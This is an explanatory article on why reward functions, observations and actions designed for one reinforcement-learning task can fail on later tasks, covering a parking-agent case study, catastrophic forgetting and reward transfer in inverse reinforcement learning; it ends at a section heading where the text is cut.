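# Why reward functions tuned for one task can fail on later tasks in continual learning

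## Rewards, observations and actions as design choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, controllers for robots and vehicles, and language models.

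In continual reinforcement learning, the tasks or the environment change over time and the agent must keep learning, whereas in the usual setting it practises one fixed task. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing research concentrates on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks destroys skill at earlier ones. Another difficulty arises before learning starts, when people decide what earns reward, what the agent observes and which actions it can take. Each of these decisions is an abstraction, a description of the environment that keeps some distinctions and drops others. Designers usually make these decisions for one task, and a choice that suits that task can fail on the next.

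### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, build it from five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
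- a reward function r(s, a), the rule that gives the agent a number at each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy π(a | s) is a way of behaving: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

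Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. Training aims to find an optimal policy, which has the highest possible value in every state.

Suppose a cleaning robot has to return to its charger. It is either "far" from the charger or "near" it, and the episode ends when it docks. It can drive forward or wait. Driving forward from "far" always leads to "near". Driving forward from "near" leads to the charger with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. Docking earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

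If the robot starts at "far", slips once and then docks, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and its return is 0.9² = 0.81. For a robot that always drives forward, the value v of "near" satisfies v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, which gives v ≈ 0.98. Discounting this by one step gives "far" a value of 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88. Waiting once at "near" before driving on also has a Q-value of 0.88, compared with 0.98 for driving on at once, so the discount alone is enough to make waiting the worse choice.

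All this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Often it gets only an observation, such as a camera image or a sensor reading, with partial information about the state. A robot with only a bumper sensor would get the same reading at "far" and at "near", and would have to work out its position from its past actions.

The dynamics mostly come from the world or a simulator of it. Designers largely choose the rest by writing the reward function, picking the sensors and features that make up the observation, and deciding which commands count as actions.

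### A sequence of tasks

Khetarpal and colleagues use "task" to mean a single stationary Markov decision process, whose states, actions, dynamics and reward stay the same throughout the task. The simplest continual problem is a series of these processes, with a switch from one to the next at particular moments. Change can also be gradual, at a limited rate. It must have some regularity, because an environment that changed arbitrarily would give the agent no consistent signal to learn from.

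Any part of the process may differ between tasks. The dynamics change when the cleaning robot moves from floorboards to thick carpet and slips more often. The reward changes when the robot's owner wants it to keep out of the nursery. A new sensor changes the observations, and a broken motor removes an action.

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual benchmarks vary the reward and the dynamics, and sometimes the observations, but keep the states and actions fixed. It also finds that nobody has thoroughly investigated changing state and action sets in the continual setting.

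Whether a change amounts to a new task depends partly on what the agent can observe. Khetarpal and colleagues show that one can rewrite any process with changing dynamics or rewards as an unchanging process in which time is a hidden variable. They give the example of an agent that drives a taxi and meets different traffic and demand at rush hour and at lunchtime. If the agent can observe the time, the hour is just another feature of the state. A designer who leaves the time out of the observations has in effect created a sequence of tasks, because the agent then faces a world that keeps changing.

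### The success metric and the training reward

In the charger example, the reward function is also the success metric, which measures whether the task was done. In practice the two usually differ. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing reward functions, describes a robot arm that must lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds. The success metric is the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold. The reward function used in training adds up separate terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it in the air.

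Designers use dense rewards, which give some credit at most steps, because success is rare at the start of training. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. With a reward only for success, nearly every attempt earns 0, and the agent cannot tell promising movements from useless ones. A dense reward provides that information. Adding terms to a reward function to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

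Designers mostly choose a reward function's terms and weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight publications that described their design process. In each case, the researchers wrote down a weighted sum and adjusted it until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This matters for continual learning because the adjusting ends when the behaviour looks right on the current task, and no step tests the reward on any other task.

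The dependence shows up in the formal statement of the problem too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the best reward function R* as

R* ∈ arg max E[F(𝒜_M(R))]

Here 𝒜_M(R) is the policy that a learning procedure 𝒜 produces in environment M under reward R, and F is that policy's score on the success metric. The expression depends on both M and 𝒜, so a reward function is best for a particular environment and learning procedure, and there is no general reason to expect it to stay best when either changes.

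In the cleaning robot example, a small change to the environment can make a tuned reward function fail. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 0.08 for every step that ends at "near", to draw the robot towards the charger. Waiting there for ever now has a return of 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. Driving on has a return of just under 1, so docking is still optimal. Then somebody puts a chair in front of the charger. From "near", the robot now needs four steps to get round the chair and dock. Each step is certain to succeed, but none earns the bonus. The detour has a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while waiting still has a return of 0.8. The reward function has not changed, but the optimal policy is now to wait beside the chair for ever. More training would not help, since it would only make the robot wait more reliably. Potential-based shaping, a restricted kind of reward shaping, leaves the optimal policy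 unchanged under any dynamics, but an ad hoc bonus like this one is not guaranteed to do so.

Booth and colleagues found a similar problem in reward functions written by practitioners. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to set up an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the success metric counted the steps it spent without hunger. Each participant chose four rewards, one for every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers then computed whether the optimal policy under those rewards achieved the best possible score on the success metric. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One participant had set a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and when the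 food was far away the optimal policy was to stay in that state and never eat.

The participants were mostly students and the grid was tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about professional robotics. It is still striking that the problem appears in such a simple environment. Although every available algorithm could have learned from the success metric alone, 97% of the participants shaped the reward.

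*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy report on reinforcement learning, points out that reward design assumes the states and actions are stable over time, or can be adjusted without much change of meaning. In continual learning that assumption may well be false. The success metric often still applies after the task changes, since "docked" means the same thing with or without the chair. The shaping terms are more likely to fail, because they encode the designers' knowledge of how to do one particular task.

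### Four reasons for poor performance

An agent may do badly after a change of task because its reward, observations, actions or hyperparameters no longer suit the task, or because it has forgotten earlier skills. These problems all show up as a low success rate, but they need different fixes.

A reward function fits a later task poorly if high reward no longer corresponds to success, or if the reward gives too little guidance to learn from. One test is to train a new agent on the later task alone, which rules out forgetting as a cause of failure. If the agent still fails after careful tuning but succeeds with a different reward function, the old reward was at fault.

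If the observations or actions do not suit a later task, changing the reward cannot fix the problem. Two situations that require different actions may look identical to the agent, or no sequence of the available actions may complete the task. Adding a sensor or a movement usually means changing the neural network too, because the size of its input layer depends on the observations and the size of its output layer depends on the actions.

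Forgetting is different because the agent once had the skill. All tasks share the same network weights, and training on a new task moves them away from the values an old task needed. The damage appears when the old task returns or when a later one builds on it. Pan and colleagues give a common measure of forgetting, which is the agent's score on a task just after training on it minus its score on the same task at the end of the whole sequence, with negative results counted as 0. A fall from 0.95 to 0.30 gives a forgetting score of 0.65. An agent that never learned the task also gets 0, so a low score can hide a failure with another cause.

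Hyperparameters are settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate and batch size, chosen before training. Values that suit one task may be wrong for the next, and standard research practice tends to hide this. Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, note that many researchers present tasks one after another but tune hyperparameters with data from all of them, which a designer facing unknown tasks could not do. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage by allowing only k percent of an experiment's data for tuning. DQN and SAC, the two widely used algorithms they tested, generally performed poorly under this restriction. Techniques that preserve a network's ability to keep learning did surprisingly well.

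A reward function is hard to judge separately from the hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues ran 5,196 reward functions through the food-and-water grid with one algorithm and ranked them by the success metric. They then changed only the discount factor, which practitioners usually pick to suit their algorithm, and ranked the functions again. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function kept the agent free of hunger for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, likewise found in a simulated parking task that they had to tune reward parameters and hyperparameters together to get stable learning. If an engineer changes only the reward and sees no improvement, the original reward may therefore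 still have been at fault.

Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to park in several kinds of space and listed similar difficulties in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They treat reward functions, states and actions together as one problem of abstraction, and add the limited capacity of neural networks as another difficulty. They leave open how designers can describe an environment in a way that suits every task the agent will later have to learn, including unforeseen ones.

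## A parking reward that worked at three angles and failed at the fourth

Nolle and colleagues came to that question through an experiment with four parking tasks that differ only in the angle of the space: perpendicular to the aisle, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. A simulated car practised them in that order, for 500,000 steps each. An episode ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time. The researchers expected an agent that could park at one angle to learn the others easily. It learned the first three tasks but failed at parallel parking.

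They had designed the reward function and tuned the hyperparameters on perpendicular parking alone, and they kept both for the other tasks. They were therefore in the same position as a designer who does not know what the agent will have to learn later.

The 2025 paper used one algorithm, PPO. In the fuller paper of 2026, Nolle and colleagues compared three, to find out whether some kinds of algorithm forget less than others:

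- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gathers experience with its current policy, adjusts the policy by a limited amount and then discards the experience.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps past experience in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from it many times over.
- Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent on experience that the model generates.

### Training on parallel parking alone

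Before training agents on the tasks in sequence, the researchers trained new agents on each task separately. They tested the current policy on 30 episodes every 10,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama. SAC and Drama learned faster than PPO, but all three struggled with parallel parking.

This is the most useful result in the two papers for diagnosis because it rules out forgetting and any habit carried over from an earlier task. A weakness peculiar to one algorithm is also unlikely, since the three algorithms learn in quite different ways. The remaining possible causes are the reward, the hyperparameters, the observations and actions, and the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Difficulty was a serious candidate because, when Nolle and colleagues sketched the path a car would take in each task, the perpendicular and diagonal paths looked alike, while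 parallel parking needed more manoeuvring.

### The 180° turn

The reward rises as the car's state gets closer to the goal state, and a collision brings a penalty. Both states include the car's heading, so a car that sits neatly in a parallel space but faces the opposite way has the largest possible heading error. It has to turn through 180° to collect the full reward, although for practical purposes it has already parked.

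Let δ be the angle between the car's heading and the goal's. A one-way reward could be −(1 − cos δ), and a symmetric reward could be −(1 − |cos δ|). These formulas illustrate the problem, but they are not the rewards used in the experiments, which both papers describe only in words.

| Angle δ | One-way reward | Symmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | −1 | −1 |
| 120° | −1.5 | −0.5 |
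| 180° | −2 | 0 |

At 120°, the one-way reward favours turning back through 120°, whereas the symmetric reward favours turning another 60° and parking facing the other way. At 180°, the one-way reward is at its lowest and the symmetric reward is at its highest.

The simulator gives an idea of what a full formula looks like. Nolle and colleagues built their tasks on highway-env, an open-source driving simulator with a ready-made parking task. Its documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, defines the parking reward as a weighted distance between the car's state and the goal state, minus a collision term. The page also remarks that choosing a reward that leads to realistic driving is a hard problem, which the project does not try to solve. With the default settings in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*, the reward at each step, leaving out collisions,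 is

r = −(|Δx| + 0.3|Δy| + 0.02|Δcos ψ| + 0.02|Δsin ψ|)^½

where Δ marks the difference between car and goal, ψ is the heading, and x and y are in hundreds of metres. A collision costs a further 5. Neither paper states whether Nolle and colleagues kept these numbers, so they can only suggest what happened.

Under the defaults, a car in exactly the right place but facing backwards gets −0.2 per step, the same as a car facing the right way in the neighbouring space, 4 metres along. If the backwards-facing car could rotate on the spot in a parallel or perpendicular space, its reward would fall to −0.22 after 45°, return to −0.2 after 90°, and only then improve. A real car cannot rotate on the spot, so it has to leave the space to turn, which also lowers its reward for position. An agent that learns by trial and error will rarely come across the whole manoeuvre by chance.

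The default success test uses the same formula, and the car has parked if its reward is above −0.12. A car facing backwards in the space has a reward of −0.2, so it fails the test, and the episode continues until the car turns round, crashes or runs out of time.

### Why the same term did no visible harm before

The reward also included the heading term in the first three tasks, which the agents learned. Nolle and colleagues do not test why the agents failed only on the fourth, but the geometry may explain it.

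One end of a perpendicular bay opens onto the aisle. In the simulator's default car park, the goal heading points into the bay, away from the aisle, so a car that drives in nose first always ends up with the rewarded heading. This is true whichever way the car was travelling along the aisle, because it has to turn 90° in either case. The agent never needs to back in, which would leave the car facing the wrong way.

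As the spaces tilt, the turn a car needs to line up with one depends on which way it is travelling along the aisle. For a space tilted by 25°, the turn is 65° in one direction and 115° in the other. At 50°, the turns are 40° and 140°, but the car can still drive in nose first and end up facing the right way. In parallel parking, they are 0° and 180°. A car travelling one way is already lined up with the goal, while a car travelling the other way can easily enter the space but gets little reward because it faces the wrong way.

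If this is right, success at parallel parking should depend on the car's starting direction. By default, the simulator picks that direction at random, so about half of episodes would begin with the car facing within 90° of the goal heading. Neither paper reports results by starting direction, though that would be an easy check.

An earlier project at the same university gives some indirect support. *Evaluation of Soft Actor Critic in Diverse Parking Environments* (Pandita, 2022), a master's dissertation supervised by Cahill, used the same simulator and a reward that also included heading. The car always started in the same place, facing west, and Pandita left out parking with the nose facing outwards. An SAC agent trained on a random mix of perpendicular, diagonal and parallel spaces parked in all 30 test episodes, so an agent can learn parallel parking with a heading term in its reward.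 With a fixed start, the agent may never have needed the 180° turn. But Pandita also used hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal, and that may have made the difference instead.

### Changing the reward, the settings or both

Nolle and colleagues first suspected that parallel parking only needed longer training or better hyperparameters. When neither solved it, they changed the reward so that a car facing directly opposite the goal direction gets the same reward as one facing the goal direction. They ran these extra experiments only with PPO.

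| Reward | Learning settings | Result on parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original, trained for 1 million steps | Success levelled off at about 60% |
| Original | Retuned for parallel parking | Never reached 100% |
| Symmetric | Original | Low success; the car stopped beside the space |
| Symmetric | Retuned for parallel parking | Learned |

Retuning involved different learning rates, larger experience buffers and larger minibatches (the batches of experience used for each update). The 2025 paper also lists longer training.

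Neither change was enough by itself, so we can't sensibly attribute a fixed share of the failure to the reward. The evidence that the original reward could not have worked is also weaker than it looks. Nolle and colleagues do not report how many settings they tried with it, or how close the best one came. The statement that it "never reached 100%" is consistent with a best result of 95%, which would make the original reward a minor problem, or 65%, which would make it the main obstacle.

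The symmetric reward may also have made the success test easier. If the experiments kept the simulator's link between reward and success, reversed cars began to count as parked, and the success rates for the two rewards measure different things. But an easier test cannot be the whole explanation, because the symmetric reward still did badly with the original settings.

That bad result is weak evidence against the symmetric reward. Özkaya and Gauger designed a reward for parallel parking, with 11 adjustable parameters, and tuned it together with three learning settings. They scored each trained agent from 0 to 100 on how well it parked. The combinations they sampled at the start averaged 26.7, and the best combination they found reached 95.6. If most settings fail even with a reward made for the task, one failure with settings tuned for another task is unsurprising.

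It is unclear why the car stopped beside the space. Özkaya and Gauger saw similar behavior when the penalty for crashing outweighed the reward for parking. Their car idled on the road and never tried to enter the gap between the parked cars. Nolle and colleagues' reward also includes a collision penalty, which they do not mention adjusting.

Another possible cause is how the reward weights errors in position. In the simulator's default car park, the aisle runs along x and the bays along y, and the default reward weights x at 1 and y at only 0.3. This makes some sense, because an error in x puts the car over the line into a neighbour's bay, while an error in y leaves it too far in or sticking out. If a designer turns a space parallel to the aisle and keeps the weights, the error in y determines whether the car is in the space or next to it. A car that faces the right way but stands 4 metres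 to the side would then get a reward of −0.11, and the default test would count it as parked. Nolle and colleagues' cars stopped beside the space and failed, so their test or weights were probably different. But the example shows that a reward's position weights, as well as its heading term, can contain assumptions about one layout.

The reward probably caused much of the failure. Its description is enough to show, whatever the success rates were, that a reversed car would score lower than one facing the goal direction, and retuning could not have changed that. It remains unclear how much a better search could have achieved with the original reward. Finding out would require giving both rewards the same tuning budget and judging them by one success test that does not depend on either.

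### Forgetting in the same experiments

Nolle and colleagues found that PPO and Drama learned perpendicular parking in the first 500,000 steps but forgot most of it soon after the switch to 25° spaces. The reward still suited the task, unlike in parallel parking.

SAC kept its skill for longer, until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer holds one million steps, so until step 1 million it was still learning from all its experience of perpendicular parking. By step 1.25 million, newer data had replaced half of that experience. A larger buffer would have delayed the loss further but used more memory. Drama forgot in much the same way as PPO. Its model of the environment may carry over between tasks, but the policy it trains inside that model is specific to one task.

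To reduce forgetting in PPO they tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = L_T(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_T is the loss on the current task, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight mattered, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The version they used keeps one running total of importance for all past tasks, so its memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

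They measured the effect by backward transfer, which is essentially Pan and colleagues' forgetting score with its sign reversed, averaged over the earlier tasks. Without EWC it was −0.904, an almost complete loss. The best EWC setting improved it to −0.764. A much stronger penalty did not reduce forgetting further, and it shrank the small benefit that earlier tasks had for later ones. Backward transfer leaves out the last task in the sequence, here parallel parking, so the misfit of the reward hardly affects these numbers. EWC could not have corrected the misfit either, because it protects what the agent has learned and does not change the reward for the current task.

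Nolle and colleagues also used the importance values to examine which weights in the PPO network mattered for each task. In agents trained on single tasks, different first-layer weights mattered for different tasks. After an agent was trained on the four tasks in sequence, mostly the same weights mattered for all of them, and these matched the weights for perpendicular parking. The agent may have reused them because they were useful, or because they were already there.

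Running the tasks in reverse order, with parallel parking first, suggests that the reward was at fault, although the two papers describe the outcome differently. The 2025 paper, which covers only PPO, reports that the agent learned none of the four tasks. The 2026 paper reports lower success on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than in the original order or in single-task training. Both attribute this to a bias from the first task. The reward could have caused that bias, since it did not suit parallel parking and the agent spent its first 500,000 steps learning from it. A reversed run with the symmetric reward would test this, but neither paper reports one.

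The 2026 paper's last variation mixed the tasks, drawing one of the four at random for each episode over 2 million steps. Success rates were close to those of the single-task runs, so one network could hold all four skills about as well as four separate networks. Mixing prevented the forgetting but did not raise parallel parking above its single-task level, which is what one would expect if the reward or the settings were at fault. Mixing also requires every task to be available from the start.

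### How other parking rewards treat a reversed car

Several parking systems published in 2026 handle heading in other ways, and each way suits some layouts better than others.

In *CoPark*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained cars to park in a shared car park while other cars moved around them. Their success test ignores differences of 180°, so driving in forwards and reversing in both count. Nolle and colleagues made the same correction, but *CoPark* builds it into the definition of success. The cars still needed other help. Wei and colleagues argue that policies trained on reward alone struggle to park precisely, so they gave theirs a precomputed path to follow. On one set of recorded parking scenes, the path raised success from 50.8% to 68.7%, and two further components raised it to 84.7%. The path planner therefore supplies some of the knowledge about how to enter a space, and that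 knowledge does not have to be in the reward.

Another approach rewards the overlap between the car's outline and the space. *ParkingWorld* (2026) rewards increases in overlap and counts a car as parked when the overlap exceeds 90% and the heading error is below 75°. Overlap alone would have solved the reversed-car problem, because a rectangle covers the same ground whichever way it faces, but with the 75° limit a reversed car earns nothing for covering the space. *REAP* (2026) also combines an overlap reward with limits on distance and angle, and adds a one-off bonus tied to the actions of a rule-based planner.

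The reward in *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) depends on the car's heading only at the end. The car gets a bonus if it finishes within set limits of the target position and heading, and the bonus shrinks as either error grows. Separate terms cover collisions, path length and smooth driving.

Özkaya and Gauger apply the heading penalty only when most of the car is inside the parking lane. Far from the space, a car often has to point away from its final heading to reach it, and an early penalty can leave it driving in circles. Delaying the penalty prevents this but does not help a reversed car, which still receives the full penalty once it is in the lane. Their reward also measures how much of the car lies within a fixed strip along the kerb. This works well for the one layout they studied, but a diagonal space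 would require a different measure.

*NeuralParker* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reward that doesn't encode a particular parking layout. At each step, the reward penalises distance travelled, sharp changes in steering and changes of direction, but not the difference between the vehicle's heading and the target heading. Heading matters only for success, which requires the vehicle to stop within 0.1 metres of a specified position and within 10° of the target heading. The agent therefore gets little guidance on the way. To compensate, Wang and colleagues start training close to the target, gradually move the starting points further away, and use a geometric method to complete the last stretch.

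Their planner is meant for delivery and service vehicles, which may have to stop at an exact angle beside a pallet or a service entrance. If a van unloads through its rear doors, facing the wrong way is a failure, and a symmetric reward could teach it to park with its cargo out of reach.

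## Rewards learned in one environment and reused after its dynamics change

The parking designers wrote their rewards by hand, and their formulas included assumptions about particular layouts. They could instead have recorded a good driver and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy given a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations of a policy, usually an expert's. A reward function fitted to data in this way is called a learned reward model.

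Learning an expert's reward function is attractive for continual learning because the reward could be reused when the environment changes. An agent that copies an expert's policy has the right actions for one environment, and these may be wrong once a wall moves or a motor fails. The expert's goal normally stays the same through such changes, so an agent that had this goal as a reward function could train again under the new dynamics. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether a reward learned from one car in one city could help train another car in another city. However, an expert's actions depend on both the goal and the dynamics, and demonstrations do not separate the two.

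### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Many algorithms rule it out by assuming that experts act partly at random but favour better actions. Such an expert would act entirely at random under a constant reward, so that reward does not fit purposeful demonstrations. But infinitely many other rewards still do, and the best-known family of them comes from potential-based shaping.

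Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ gives every state a number, and the designer may choose it freely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original. To see why, add up the extra terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

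[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, provided Φ is bounded and equals 0 in states where the episode ends. The return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The cancellation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the result holds in every environment with the same γ.

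The cleaning robot's ad hoc bonus of 0.08 for every step that ended at "near" made it wait beside the chair for ever. Suppose the designers instead use a potential of 0.5 at "near" and 0 everywhere else. Driving from "far" to "near" now gives a reward of 0.45, which still draws the robot towards the charger. Each step of waiting at "near" gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so waiting for ever has a return of −0.5. The detour round the chair has a return of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23, so the robot takes it.

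Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to a reward function other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values come from the potential, so the shaping amounts to a better first guess about the value of each state.

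A designer can therefore use potentials to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. The same theorem creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. The expert behaves identically under every choice of Φ, so it is impossible to tell from the demonstrations how much shaping a learned reward contains.

### A stored reward after the actions swap

Hidden shaping is harmful when the learned reward stores it in the wrong form. Suppose an agent starts in state A, with γ = 0.9. Going left leads to state N, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever and so has a value of 10. Going right leads to state F, which gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever and so has a value of 6. The step out of A gives no reward, so going left has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right has a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The agent should therefore go left, and A has a value of 9.

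Shaping this reward with Φ equal to the true value of each state gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6 for going right. Every later step has a reward of 0. In N, for example, it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. An expert's demonstrations fit the shaped reward perfectly. A learned reward that takes only the state and action as input would store 0 for going left at A and −3.6 for going right.

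Then the environment changes and the two actions swap destinations.

| Action at A | Stored reward | True return before the swap | True return after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Right | −3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |

The stored reward still favours left because it encodes where each action used to lead as well as the goal. An agent that trains on it therefore goes to F and earns 5.4 instead of a possible 9. The theorem still holds. If the agent recomputes the shaping from the state it actually reaches, it gets −3.6 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes right.

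In the demonstrations, "left" never led to F, so the data do not determine the reward for that step, even if the learned reward takes the next state as an extra input.

### Keeping the shaping out of the reward

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, an algorithm designed to separate the goal from the shaping. AIRL trains a policy together with a discriminator, which classifies steps as the expert's or the policy's. In each round, the policy generates new experience, the discriminator trains on it, and the policy then trains on a reward that is higher for steps that look like the expert's.

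The discriminator has a particular form. In the simplest version it estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is the function to be learned and π is the current policy. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so D = ½ everywhere and f(s, a) = log π(a | s). Fu and colleagues show that this equals the advantage, the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state. In the left/right example, leaving aside the expert's randomness, the advantages at A are 0 and −3.6. The simple version therefore learns exactly the kind of reward that fails after a swap.

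AIRL splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward g takes only the current state as input, and the potential h can absorb the shaping. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected, and the true reward depends only on the state, then a perfectly trained g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant.

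The constant is harmless in tasks that never end, but it can change which behavior is best in tasks that stop on success. If the cleaning robot's learned reward includes an extra 0.2 at every step until it docks, waiting at "near" forever has a return of 2, while driving on has a return of about 1.2.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They give two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state. The first is that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and explains the expert's behaviour in the training environment, provided that environment is connected. An environment is connected if a chain of links joins every state to every other, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The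 second theorem, the converse, is that any learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

The converse is too broad as stated, because potential-based shaping computed from the state actually reached depends on more than the current state but still preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that rewards that differ only by such shaping and positive scaling rank policies the same way in every environment. The converse does hold for rewards stored by state and action. The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof is a reward of this kind, much like the left/right example.

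The proof that a state-only reward transfers has a more serious gap, because it works only for deterministic dynamics. An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how transfer can fail when the dynamics are random. The true reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, the only two states. In the training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. The states are linked, as the theorem requires. But since actions make no difference, the expert acts at random, and the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, explains this behavior just as well. In a new environment where actions do matter, the optimal policy for the reversed reward scores about 4.8 below the best possible, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10.

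Demonstrations carry little information about the goal wherever the expert's choices have little effect, not only in the extreme case where they have none. No restriction on the form of the reward can supply the missing information.

### The maze and the ant

The 2017 experiments tested transfer directly in a small set of random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version that took both state and action as input recovered a shaped advantage. When the dynamics changed, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, but the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

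In one of the researchers' continuous-control tasks, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by taking a passage to the left of a wall. After the reward had been learned, they moved the passage to the right. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on the state-action rewards took the old route, which was now blocked, as did a policy copied from the original maze.

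The other task used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The algorithms used an intact ant to learn a reward for running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is a related method that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL is an imitation method that learns a policy without a reusable reward.

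| What the disabled ant received | Result |
|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3, crawled forward on its hind legs |
| AIRL reward, state and action | No forward movement |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The new gait is good evidence that the state-only reward described the goal and not the old way of walking. The agent had to turn to face forwards before it crawled, whereas the intact ant ran sideways. But it scored only about 41% as much as an agent trained with the true reward. The GAN-GCL results also show that a state-only input alone is not enough. That method had already learned poorly in most of the original tasks.

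Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance even without transfer. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1811.2. The gap was smaller on the intact ant, where AIRL scored 1238.6 with the state-action reward and 1089.3 with the state-only one. A state-only reward cannot penalize the agent for the effort of its movements, which may explain part of the loss.

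### Later tests of AIRL

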